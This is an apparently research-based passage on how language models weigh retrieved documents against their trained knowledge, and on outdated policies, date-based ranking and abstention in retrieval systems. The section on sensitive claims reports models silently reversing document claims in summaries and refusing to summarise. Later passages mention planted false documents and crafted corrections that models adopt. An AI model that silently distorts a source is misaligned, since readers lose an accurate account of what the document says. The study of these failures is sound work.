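By default, most of these models followed a single unsupported sentence almost every time. Letting the model answer first reduced this, but only if its answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier turn. When a message told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, it still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. DeepSeek was less resistant than its 53.4% rate suggests, because it gave neither answer in another 25.5% of cases.

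After committing to an answer, the models were also generally less likely to follow the false sentence when the fact was well known. Claude followed it on 95.3% of the obscure questions and 71.7% of the famous ones, and GPT-5.5 on 94.6% and 71.0%. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, but its table gives that figure for the obscure ones.) The regression results imply that a tenfold increase in page views cut the odds of following the sentence by 58% to 69%, depending on the model. Gemini's result was the least certain, and its rate barely differed between the two groups.

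The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude went from following the same sentence every time to following it 7.6% of the time. Llama and DeepSeek responded much less to that instruction.

The study is limited by having a single author and by questions that lean heavily toward films, books and other creative works. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many conflicts both answers were wrong, and switching from one to the other did not reduce accuracy. The percentages show how often the models followed the false sentence, but not how often it replaced a correct answer. Jeripity Venkata separated the two cases in the single-message version of the second condition. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about equally often whether it had originally got the question wrong (98.3%) or right (98.2%). Llama followed it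 on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right.

A bare sentence before a question is also quite unlike a retrieved policy page. A person who read "The director of this film is John Farrow. Who directed it?" might well treat the first sentence as a premise of the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the study.

### How a model can fail in both directions

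Models told to use only a document, or only their own knowledge, can still use the source they should ignore. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that GPT-5.2 did this under both instructions.

The researchers started with questions that had at least two acceptable answers, each backed by a real passage. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. For GPT-5.2, this left 7,250 questions. Each question came with one of several passages: one that agreed with the model, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it implausibly. In one implausible passage, the US Navy adopted the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed.

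When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible passage that contradicted it, and 33.7% with a plausible one that did. When it was instructed to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge.

It may seem odd that one model both trusts documents too much and trusts them too little. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let D be how convincing the passage is, M how firmly the model learned its own answer, and w the weight on the passage, between 0 and 1. The passage's answer wins if

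wD > (1 − w)M.

An instruction that worked perfectly would set w to 1 or 0. Suppose instead that "use only the document" sets it to 0.8 and "use your own knowledge" sets it to 0.3. The results below use M = 1, with D = 3 for a plausible passage and D = 0.2 for an implausible one. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Instruction | Passage | wD | (1 − w)M | Answer comes from | As instructed? |
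|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Plausible | 0.90 | 0.70 | Passage | No |
| Own knowledge | Implausible | 0.06 | 0.70 | Memory | Yes |
| Only the document | Plausible | 2.40 | 0.20 | Passage | Yes |
| Only the document | Implausible | 0.16 | 0.20 | Memory | No |

The instruction shifts the model toward the intended source each time, but the model may still follow the other source if its influence is strong enough. Actual results are less consistent. When models were supposed to use only the document, they also lost some accuracy on plausible passages that contradicted what they knew. They did well when asked only to copy out the sentence that answered the question, so they probably didn't just fail to find the answer in the passage.

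The calculation may also help explain why GPT-5.5, when told to use its own knowledge, resisted false sentences so well in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, while GPT-5.2 did so badly here. A randomly drawn film director is much less convincing than a real passage supporting a real alternative answer, and Jeripity Venkata's instruction included a warning about errors. In the cases outside the 33.7%, GPT-5.2 had often moved from one defensible answer to another, against instructions, so it was not necessarily wrong about the world.

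Models are more likely to follow a passage that contradicts what they know when it gives reasons. Sun and colleagues added an explanation supporting the passage's answer. With the open model Qwen2.5-14B, this raised accuracy on document-only questions from 70.2% to 85.5%, but lowered accuracy on questions it should have answered from memory from 25.7% to 4.1%. A model may therefore be more likely to follow a company policy that gives a persuasive but outdated justification than one that only states a rule.

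### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later positions in the text. Other components, called feed-forward layers, add information learned in training. When a model has read "The capital of Poland is London" and must name the capital, some components make the answer "London" more likely and others make "Warsaw" more likely.

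Sun and colleagues report that in 2024 Zhuoran Jin and co-authors found some attention heads that mainly recall training knowledge and others that mainly carry over information from the context. Jin's group proposed switching off or adjusting the heads that cause a conflict. If these roles were fixed, a model's owner could in principle set how strongly it favors documents by adjusting a few heads.

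The roles of attention heads do not seem to be fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and co-authors in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The effect of adjusting several heads at once also differed from the sum of their separate effects. In their own experiments on world capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues checked after each layer whether the model's internal state favored the document's answer or the one learned in training. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

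In the paper's tests, changing only the form of the question moved a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). For Qwen3-14B, one of the biggest contrasts was between an ordinary question and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of". Further training after the initial phase had no consistent effect. It lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family, but in the Ministral-3 family, the version trained to follow instructions relied on memory 20.9 points more.

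There may still be a simpler pattern at a higher level. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that one direction in a model's internal state controls whether it answers from the document or from memory. The internal state is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of changes to that list. Adding or reducing this pattern shifted the model's answers toward the document or toward memory. A direction found with simple factual conflicts also worked in RAG, stored-memory and rule-following tasks.

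The two findings are compatible, because many heads with changing roles could all feed into one such balance. But interventions that work on one kind of conflict can do little on another. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, scrambling part of the internal state in four layers of Qwen3-8B cut its preference for the document from 88% to 37% on passages with swapped answers. On ConflictQA, the same change lowered it only from 98% to 85%. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually cannot make such changes and has to rely on instructions.

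### Disbelief and sensitive claims

A model might follow a document that contradicts what it knows but reproduce it less accurately. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with local facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia. They gave nine open models short data entries and asked them to put each entry into sentences. Some entries were true, some had names or dates swapped, and some used invented names. Another model scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

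Texts from the swapped data scored on average only 0.049 points lower than texts from the true data. Sometimes a model corrected the data. When given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, for example, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical date, 1620. Such corrections had little effect on the average score.

This may be partly because the models often did not recognize that an entry was false. When asked to sort the entries into true, altered and fictional, even the best model was right only 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore grouped the results by how each model had labeled the entries. Faithfulness still barely differed for the largest models, averaging 4.92 on entries they had labeled as altered and 4.94 on those they had labeled as true.

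Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99.1% of the false sentences about films and similar subjects, but it was much less faithful to a set of documents that included harmful or offensive claims. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which matched what models have learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. The topics included health misinformation and social bias, along with mathematics and ordinary facts. The model summarized only 66.7% of the contradicting documents faithfully, 32.3 points below its rate for the matching ones.

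The results differ partly because the tests count different things. Zahraei and colleagues counted a response as unfaithful if the model refused, weakened the claim or inserted a word such as "debunked", but they accepted a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer. On the sensitive topics, Claude refused 46.6% of the time, though a refusal is visible to the reader. One version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the document's claim without any warning in 46.9% of cases. On subjective topics, where models have no firm answer of their own, nearly all summaries were faithful.

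Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the problem to a training stage called direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one Tulu-3 model, the gap between matching and contradicting documents grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during this stage. They suggest this happens because training penalizes repeating a harmful claim, even in a faithful summary. Asking models to reason before summarizing often made the problem worse. When Claude was asked to do this, only 10.3% of its summaries of contradicting documents were faithful.

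A model that handles refund policies faithfully could therefore still alter the content of complaints, clinical notes or extremist material when an organization uses it to summarize them. Correcting a false health claim may protect a reader, but if the model reverses the claim without noting the change, the summary misrepresents the document.

These conflicts also affect models that grade other models. Kochelka and colleagues found a penalty of 0.049 with Kimi K3 as the grader, which agreed well with human ratings, and 0.177 for the same texts with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o was told only to compare an answer about treating toothache with a reference answer. The answer matched the reference, but it repeated dangerous advice from its source passage, such as applying motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. Operators who measure faithfulness with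 an automatic grader may get scores that partly reflect what the grader learned in training.

### Artificial conflicts and real retrieval

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers invented or selected the contradictions. Hagström and colleagues (2025) instead collected real fact-checking evidence for and against public claims, in a dataset called DRUID. As mentioned earlier, knowledge conflicts were rare in this evidence. Augenstein, one of the researchers, says artificial tests exaggerated "context repulsion", in which a passage makes a model less likely to give the answer the passage supports.

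In the real material, models made more use of passages from fact-checking sites, possibly because these are direct and assertive. They also made more use of passages that closely resembled the question, and were less faithful to long passages. How much a model used a passage had little relation to whether the passage referred to outside sources, and no single feature reliably predicted failure.

According to a summary by Sun and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kortukov and co-authors found that models given real documents updated their answers more reliably than artificial tests had suggested. But a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the passage, even in passing.

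Augenstein also describes an earlier dataset on which models were easier to persuade about facts that never change than about facts that change often. An operator would want roughly the opposite, since a fresh document is most valuable for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata tried to reproduce the pattern by counting edits to Wikidata entries and found no effect, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

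Conflicts are rare in DRUID, but that gives a company only limited reassurance. The dataset covers public claims, which models have often learned something about, while they have seldom learned anything about a company's internal procedures. The artificial tests, in which models followed the document at high rates, are probably a better guide than DRUID to how a model will treat a wrong internal page.

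### What "answer only from the documents" does

For simple facts, most models already follow a lone document almost every time, so the usual instruction to answer only from the retrieved documents adds little. With that instruction, all five models in Jeripity Venkata's experiments followed the document 100% of the time. The instruction removes the remaining exceptions whether the document is right or wrong, so the accuracy of the answers then depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the knowledge base.

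The instruction does not completely stop the model from using its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 still lost about 31 points on implausible passages, and the prompts Zahraei and colleagues tried did not solve the problem of altered summaries. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, telling models to treat the data as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012 points, and 88% of the texts kept the same score.

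More forceful instructions do not reliably fix the problem either. Sun and colleagues compared mild wording with orders that the model "MUST strictly and exclusively" use a given source. With the stricter wording, average scores across their tasks rose from 45.7 to 49.5 for the small model Mistral-7B but fell from 45.2 to 30.8 for OLMo2-7B. They did not make this comparison with larger models, which may react differently.

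An operator could instead tell the model to trust its own knowledge over the documents. That would protect some well-known facts, but the model would also discard correct documents, including the new policies and private information the operator built the system to provide. Jeripity Venkata suggests a milder version, in which the model checks claims from unverified sources against what it knows. Nobody has yet shown how well that works against someone who plants false documents.

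A third option is to ask the model to report both answers when sources disagree. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models two contradictory passages and asking for an answer that reflected both. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible. A common mistake across the models was to give only one of the two answers.

This option also requires the second answer to be in either another passage or the model's memory. If the shop's retriever finds only the old refund page and the model is told to use nothing else, it will almost certainly tell the customer that she has 30 days, even if it learned the 60-day rule in training.

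## Experiments with outdated and superseded documents

In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, researchers made up the false document. An outdated document was true when written, so it reads like any other reliable page, and its replacement is often in the same knowledge base. A test with outdated documents therefore has to measure both which version the retriever returns and which version the model follows when given both.

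### Old and new versions of Wikipedia

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *HoH*, from monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with those of June 1 and July 1, 2024. Software compared the two copies of each article to find sentences that had changed. Many edits change only the wording, so a small language model selected the pairs of sentences in which a fact had changed. The researchers trained this model on pairs that three people had checked, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Another model turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. By the November copy, this process had produced 96,124 questions and a collection of 219,463 documents, including old and new versions of the articles.

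As in Pham Van and Tran's experiments, the score is an average, given as a percentage, in which a right answer counts as 1, "I don't know" as 0, and a wrong or misleading answer as −1.

The researchers tested three open models on 10,000 of the questions. Every passage showed the date of its last change, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prioritize the latest information. Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.1 when given the current passage and one distracting passage, which covered a similar subject but did not contain the answer. Adding five more distracting passages lowered the score by about one point. Adding one outdated passage instead of those five lowered it to 67.0 and raised the share of wrong answers from roughly 4% to 14%.

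The order of the passages also affected the scores. The table gives the scores for the same three passages (one current, one outdated and one distracting) in different orders.

| Order of passages | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match first | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| Newest first | 79.5 | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Oldest first | 54.0 | 40.5 | 52.2 |

Putting the newest passage first helped the largest model but badly hurt Qwen, perhaps because Qwen gives more weight to whatever comes last. With that order and five distracting passages, Qwen scored −2.8, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Operators who sort passages by date should therefore test the order on the model they use.

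The problem began in retrieval, where an ordinary keyword search put a current document in its top five results for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ouyang and colleagues then changed the search to score documents lower the older they were. This cut the outdated hits to 50%, but it also cut the current hits to 70%, probably because the penalty also lowers the scores of pages that are old but still correct, and newer pages on other subjects can then outrank them.

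The outdated documents in this test were mostly earlier versions of the current articles, so they closely resembled them. In a company, an old rule may instead remain in a slide deck or an email that looks nothing like the new policy. All three models tested date from 2024.

### Why similarity search cannot see validity

Suppose a shop has an old refund page and a current one, and one allows 30 days for returns while the other allows 60. A customer who asks how long she has to return a coat mentions neither number, so her question matches both pages about equally well. The old page's text and embedding stay the same when its rule lapses. Someone decided to change the rule after the page was written, and may have recorded that decision elsewhere.

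*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. The system stored every version of a fact as a separate statement, without dates in the text. On 468 questions about the current facts, embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time and keyword search 59%, which is about as well as picking a version at random would do.

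Naming the version in the question does not always lead the search to the right page. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked for the default value of a setting called "bias" in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library. Version 2.0 has no such setting. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the pages for later versions describe the setting and so match the question better.

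Sometimes the right version is an older one. A lawyer may need an article of law as it stood in 1999, before lawmakers extended it to cover housing. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) calls the failure to find the text in force at a given time "diachronic blindness". The shop has the same problem if a customer bought her coat while the 30-day rule still applied.

### Outdated guidance and newer models

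*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a four-decade doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly without a document. They then gave the model one short outdated recommendation and told it to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge.

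GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when it received an outdated recommendation. It lost a smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small. Size did not protect the open models. Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct answers in medicine and 17% in software. When six open models received the current medical recommendation instead, none lost a correct answer.

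A model that follows a direct instruction to follow a document is arguably behaving correctly, but many operators give similar instructions. Two small open models lost 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers even without the instruction, and 66% and 75% with it. The standard prompt also described the outdated recommendation as the "most current" one available. This label had no detectable effect when the models were told to follow the document, but it increased one model's errors when they were not.

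Asking a model whether a document is out of date does not reliably prevent wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of 87 outdated medical recommendations "uncertain" when asked about their status. But on 49 questions where it had given that label and could otherwise answer correctly, it still failed 36 times when given the outdated text. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. Ouyang and colleagues also found that models sometimes identified a passage as outdated but still answered incorrectly.

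### Company policies and a stale index

For *LayerRAG-Bench*, Shams (2026) invented 80 company policies, each with a current and a superseded version, and asked about each policy in three wordings. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered these 240 questions under nine conditions. In one condition, the search index was stale, so the search could not find the current policy. Each condition ran with and without software that repairs badly formatted data, which gave 38,880 records in total.

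When there were no faults, the models succeeded about 91% of the time. With a stale index, they never succeeded. That result is almost entirely due to the scoring, because success required the system to retrieve the current document, and the stale index did not contain it. How the models failed is more informative than their success rate.

The abstract mentions stale evidence and data from the wrong session together as causes of answers that look grounded but are wrong, but data from the wrong session led to such answers far more often. Under the stale index, only 15 of 2,160 records (0.7%) in the mode without repairs contained a grounded but wrong answer, and most of the others had no usable answer. When the system supplied data from the wrong session, the figure was 77.6%. In one such case, the model answered 30 days from the wrong session's text when the right answer was 45.

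This test therefore does not show that models confidently repeat superseded policies, as GPT-5.5 did with medical guidance. Shams's documents came with metadata (labels stored alongside the text), which the models may have taken as a sign that something was wrong. The metadata in the prompts also included a field with the answer from that version of the policy, so the accuracy figures measure the whole system and are weak evidence of how well the models read policy text. Shams has since removed the field.

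A separate test of the retriever without a language model is more informative. The right version ranked first for 90% of the questions when the ranking used each document's status and year, 48% when it did not, and 55% when the metadata was corrupted. The retriever also predicted which department a question concerned, and removing that prediction raised the figure to 97.5%. These results come from one author's synthetic policies, which are much tidier than most company files. Each question also had three wordings, which are not independent tests.

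### Values revised across chats, slides and reports

Facts at work often change without anyone publishing a new policy. Someone corrects a number in a chat, a colleague updates the report, and the old number stays in the slides. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for 30 projects based on public papers and government reports. Its 7,140 records include messages, emails, meeting notes, charts and slides, with every old version kept. Of the 1,613 questions, 424 concern conflicting or revised values. Some of these ask for an earlier value, whereas EnterpriseRAG-Bench, another simulated workplace, accepts only the latest one.

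GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall accuracy of the ten models. The table shows its results when the retriever supplied 10 or 50 records.

| Kind of question | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.6% | 68.0% |
| Find a stated value or name | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Resolve a conflict between sources | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| Give the value at a certain time, or trace its revisions | 32.5% | 56.1% |
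| Recognize that the records hold no answer | 65.5% | 72.4% |

The best overall result in the paper was 77.2%, with 100 records and a larger retriever. Much of the difficulty is in the search. Ten records contained only 41% of the evidence the questions required, and even 100 records from the larger retriever contained 67%. The low scores on conflicts therefore do not by themselves show that the model reasons badly about them. The smallest models gained little or nothing from the extra records.

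Some mistakes look like errors of reasoning. In one project, a deadline moved from September 1 at 20:00 to September 2 at 18:00, and both times stayed in the chat. A model correctly gave the current deadline, but when asked for the previous one, it repeated the current one. In another project, several files contained different interview counts, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 when asked about a newly added row with a count of 23.

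GPT-5.6 Luna graded all the answers and also ranked second in the test, so its grades may have been biased toward answers in its own style. The test did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models.

### Ranking by date

The simplest remedy is to use dates in the ranking. When Murshed took the two best matches for each question and put the more recent one first, the current version came first 93% of the time, up from 46%.

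Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that combines similarity with date. A document d gets the following score for a question q:

s(d, q) = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions supersession. Suppose the old refund page has a similarity of 0.82 and the new one 0.80, and neither mentions supersession. Similarity alone would put the old page first. With recency, the old page scores 0.41 and the new one 0.90. But if the shop moves its files to another system and the old page gets the later date, the old page scores 0.91 and the new one 0.40.

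Each collection in the experiments had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the rule reduced the share of correct answers that models lost by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but most of the harm remained. GPT-4o, for example, still lost 61% of its correct answers in law, compared with 70% without the rule. The gains nearly disappeared when the documents had no dates. When the dates were wrong, the rule never chose the current document.

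The people who keep the documents also have to decide whether to record the date someone wrote a file, last edited it or copied it into the index, or the date its rule took effect. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model sees a date that is irrelevant to the question. The researchers gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and an added "collected on" date.

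One question was which ice hockey team Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The older version of the page gave the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins. In one condition, the newer version had July 16 as its collection date and the older one had July 17. In the other, the researchers swapped these two dates. Across 595 pages, the swap lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models, even though the text and revision dates stayed the same. Phi-4 fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. Most of the loss remained when the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date.

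GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so the problem may matter less to operators who use the strongest models. Others can reduce the risk by leaving collection dates out of the prompt. In three of the five open models, this improved accuracy compared with showing both versions' actual collection date.

### Stating when a rule applies

Even an accurate publication date does not show whether a document is still valid. A safety procedure from 2015 may still be in force, while a price list from last month may have lapsed. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model could tell age from validity, using 50 recommendations that were later reversed. They showed the model each old recommendation twice and changed only the date on which it had to answer, so that the recommendation was valid the first time and superseded the second.

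When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in just 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 when this was written as a sentence and in all 50 when it was given as a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

The comparison slightly favors validity dates, because the prompt with an end date gave the model information it might otherwise have lacked. But an operator's model usually lacks this information too, and for internal policies someone has to supply it.

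A retriever can also use validity dates to rank documents before the model reads them. *TimelyRAG* (2026) distinguishes the time when a text entered the collection from the time to which it applies, and gives priority to the latter. It ranks a document lower the further the date in question is from the document's period of validity. The distance is zero within that period and grows with the time before its start or after its end. For a question about a coat bought in February, the retriever would then find the rule in force that month, even if the shop has since changed it.

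Version labels can serve the same purpose for manuals and laws. Stuhlmann and colleagues, using GPT-5.4-mini, raised accuracy on questions about software documentation from 40.5% to 85.5% by identifying the right document and version and searching only there. This simple filter did about as well as a more complex graph of versions. Adding a record of what had changed between versions raised accuracy to 94.4%. The full system correctly answered 74.8% of questions about five amended UK laws, compared with 24.5% for ordinary search. Most of the question types were designed to depend on versions, so the gains would be smaller in everyday use.

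Dates cannot always replace version labels. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for version 3.6.15 is newer than the documentation for 3.8.10. Companies have the same problem when they keep separate rules for different countries or product lines and revise them at different times.

The system also depends on a complete archive. When the researchers removed about three-quarters of the versions, it named the exact version that introduced a change for 20% of questions, down from 82%. It still identified which two remaining versions the change fell between 85% of the time. An organization that keeps only some of its old policies may therefore learn that a rule changed between 2022 and 2025, but not exactly when.

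Validity dates need later upkeep because the author of a policy usually knows when it starts but not when it will end. Whoever approves the replacement must go back and add an end date to the old document. *post-graph-rag* (2026) notes that most collections rarely give such dates in the text. Its system instead treats a later document as replacing an earlier one when the two make claims that cannot both be true. An operator must supply the documents in the right order and specify which kinds of claims exclude each other. The system discards vague dates, on the grounds that a wrong date does more harm than a missing one.

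### Removing old versions

If only the current version remains in the knowledge base, the retriever cannot pick an outdated one. Murshed tested systems that overwrite an old statement when a new one arrives. The best one ranked the current version first 97% of the time, and its top five results never contained both versions. It also stored fewer than half as many statements.

This worked because every statement used the subject's full name. Software can remove an old version only if it recognizes that two documents concern the same thing. When later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the same system put the current version first only 17% of the time. A system that overwrote statements with similar embeddings fell from 86% to 51%. A list of alternative names brought the result back up to 78%.

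*GVD* (2026) describes a way to find different versions of the same guidelines, even after extensive rewriting. The method averages the embeddings of all the rules in each document to find likely matches, then compares those documents rule by rule. Most of the rules in each document must have a counterpart in the other, so that a short list of rules is not mistaken for a new version of a long manual. Someone who knows the documents would still need to confirm the match, because two departments may have similar but separate rules.

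Marking a document as invalid has no effect unless the search checks the mark. Murshed found that Graphiti, a commercial-style memory system for AI agents, marked superseded facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines five memory systems for this problem. It points out that checking a record's source will not catch a revoked policy, because the policy did come from the organization.

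Deleting the old deadline also means the shop can no longer look up the rule for a coat bought last year. A reasonable compromise is to move old versions to an archive that the ordinary search leaves out. Someone then has to be responsible for each policy and know where the copies are, including those in handbooks and training slides.

### Showing both versions

An operator could instead give the model both versions and let it choose. The HoH results suggest this is risky, because Llama-3.1-70B lost about 22 points when it received an outdated passage along with the current one, even with dates on both.

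Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first result for every question. One had removed old versions and the other had kept them, so only the later results differed. When the prompt showed no dates, answers were more accurate without the old versions, by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 points with another. With one of the models, putting the most recent version first but leaving the old one beside it gave worse answers than the original search order. A retriever can therefore score better on finding the current version while the system's answers get worse.

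Showing both versions is most useful when the reader needs to know that a rule has changed, or when nobody knows which version applies. The prompt should then state when each version is valid. If the people who keep the documents have not recorded that information, the model has to guess.

### Corrections to precomputed memory

Some systems save the model's processed form of a document so that it doesn't have to reread the whole text for every question. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested what happens when a fact changes after the system has saved this memory. Editing the original file does not change the saved copy, so the operator has to rebuild the memory or supply a correction alongside it.

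Shepard gave Llama-3.1-8B texts of about 6,000 tokens, each containing one outdated fact and a sentence correcting it. Each question required combining two facts, and Shepard kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. With a single correction, the model answered about a third of these questions correctly. When the correction was one of 512 updates, it answered fewer than a tenth correctly. Adding the same amount of text that revised nothing did much less harm, so the competing updates caused most of the decline.

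The results with one correction were almost the same whether the model reread the old text or used a saved copy, so they are relevant to ordinary RAG as well. A short notice that a rule has changed may not be enough if the full old policy is still in the context.

The wording of the correction mattered a great deal. When the correction included the question it applied to, the model used it about 93% of the time. But the model also adopted a false value 88% of the time when the correction was worded to match the question. Staff could word urgent corrections this way to make them more effective, but they would have to control who can write them.

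Rebuilding is more reliable but can take a lot of computation. Shepard also tested compressed memories that require training, adding one patient record at a time over 13 rounds. Training only on the new record took about a fifteenth as much computation as starting over, but by the end the result was not measurably better than never updating the memory. Including half of the earlier training material took about half as much computation as starting over and worked about as well. These figures come from one set of records and one small model from 2024. In a brief check, another small model used corrections more often. The people who keep the documents need to report every change that affects a saved memory, so that someone can rebuild it.

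### Declining to answer

If the current version of a document is missing, the best response is often to abstain. In the HoH experiments, models often abstained when the search found nothing relevant, but they gave many more wrong answers when it found only an outdated passage.

Software outside the model can block answers when the evidence is unsafe. Shams compared an ordinary system with one that checked the state of the evidence before allowing an answer. On eight questions under nine conditions, the ordinary system responded appropriately in 36 of 72 cases, and the one with checks did so in all 72. The system with checks gave 24 correct answers and the ordinary one gave 25, so the improvement came from declining to answer when the evidence was unsafe. The experiment was small and used only one model, and Shams had defined in advance which conditions were unsafe.

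In practice, the people who keep the documents have to supply that information, for example by setting a review date for each page. The software can then decline to answer from a page whose date has passed, but this also withholds correct answers when an overdue page is still accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 customer questions, 100 depended on overdue pages that were right half the time. Declining all 100 would prevent 50 wrong answers and withhold 50 correct ones. The rule therefore makes more sense for questions about medicine doses, where a wrong answer can do more harm, than for questions about coat returns.

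## Experiments in which the answer is missing from the knowledge base

Suppose a customer asks the shop's AI system whether she can return a coat she bought in a sale. The system finds only the general refund page, which allows refunds within 60 days and doesn't mention sales. The shop may have a separate page on sale goods that the retriever missed, in which case the system should search again. If nobody wrote one, only a member of staff can answer. The general page may also be incomplete, because its author left out an exception for sale goods. The page then looks like a full answer, and nothing in it prompts the system to search again or ask anyone.

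### Why a failed search proves little

When a page is missing from the context, the model can't determine whether the retriever missed it or nobody wrote it. The surrounding software usually can't either, because it has no list of everything the knowledge base should contain.

How likely it is that a page exists after a search has failed depends on p, the chance that someone wrote the page, and r, the chance that the retriever finds a page that exists:

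P(page exists | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search finds a page that exists, using a large collection of synthetic company documents. Keyword search put the right document in its top ten for 77.7% of plainly worded questions, but for only 43.2% of questions that described the subject in a roundabout way. If there is a 90% chance (an invented figure) that a page exists before the search, a failed search still leaves a 67% chance that it exists for a plainly worded question, and an 84% chance for a roundabout one. The retriever would have to find nearly 99% of existing pages for a failed search to leave less than a 10% chance. "I couldn't find a rule on sale goods" is therefore a much safer answer than "we have no rule on sale goods".

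A missing entry can justify a firm no, but only if the source is complete and covers everything the question is about. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase isn't in the conference's complete list of titles, the answer is no. If it is only missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete list that covers just the main track, the answer is unknown.

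Min and colleagues used 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples to test whether models treat partial evidence as complete. The examples in each pair had the same question and facts and differed only in how they described what the source covered. Models from three families often answered "no" when the evidence was partial and the correct answer was "unknown", especially when the text only implied that the evidence was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced these errors with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the list was complete. Models also treated partial evidence as complete in examples from real conference proceedings, though the strength of this tendency varied by model and prompt.

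*ClosureBench* (2026) gives models an explicit rule about what a missing record means. Models still tended to answer "unknown" when the prompt declared the relevant record complete and the right answer was "false". A program that always interprets missing records the same way would score 70% on this test while failing every case in which the rule changes the answer, so a decent overall score doesn't show that a model follows the rule.

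An operator who labels a list as complete may therefore get only part of the benefit. Chunking is another problem, because the model may receive the heading that calls the list complete but only half of the entries.

### Twenty questions with no answer

The documents in EnterpriseRAG-Bench belong to an invented AI company called Redwood Inference. Language models wrote about 500,000 of them, more than half of which are workplace chats. The researchers then misfiled some documents and made near-copies of others with certain facts changed. Their 500 questions fall into ten categories, including one of 20 questions that the collection can't answer.

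GPT-5.4 answered the questions using three kinds of search. The agent could explore the files with command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question.

| Search method | All 500 questions | Documents conflict (20) | Every relevant document needed (20) | No answer exists (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 68.8% | 90% | 40% | 100% |
| Embedding search | 51.4% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
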